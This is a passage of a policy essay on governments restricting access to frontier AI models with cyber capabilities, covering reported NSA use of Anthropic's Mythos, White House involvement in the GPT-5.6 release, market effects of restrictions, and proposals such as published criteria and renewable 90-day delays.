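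Restricting access does not guarantee purely defensive use, because governments can also use the models for their own purposes. Chatham House reports that Anthropic's engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. It also warns of a growing gap in cyber security between countries with access and those without. Tech Policy Press reports that the letter that first reopened Mythos 5 gave access to Anthropic's own foreign employees and to listed organisations, which the Commerce Secretary called "certain trusted partners". The White House then intervened in the release of GPT-5.6. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, by the commentator thezvi, welcomes the end of a policy of doing nothing but objects strongly to opaque, political decisions about who gets the best models.

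By keeping cheap rivals off the market, restrictions could also protect the profits that leading developers need to repay their lenders, which might reduce the risk of a financial crisis. But customers would pay more, and banks and hospitals would depend on fewer suppliers, so one outage could affect more of them at once. Leading developers would also have a financial reason to exaggerate the danger of open models.

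A restriction is less open to abuse if the government publishes its criteria, lets developers appeal and treats allied defenders by the same rules as domestic ones. It should also expire unless officials can show what defenders are doing with the extra time. For example, a 90-day delay on a cyber capability might be renewable only if the agency in charge publishes how many serious flaws defenders have fixed and how many users have installed the fixes.
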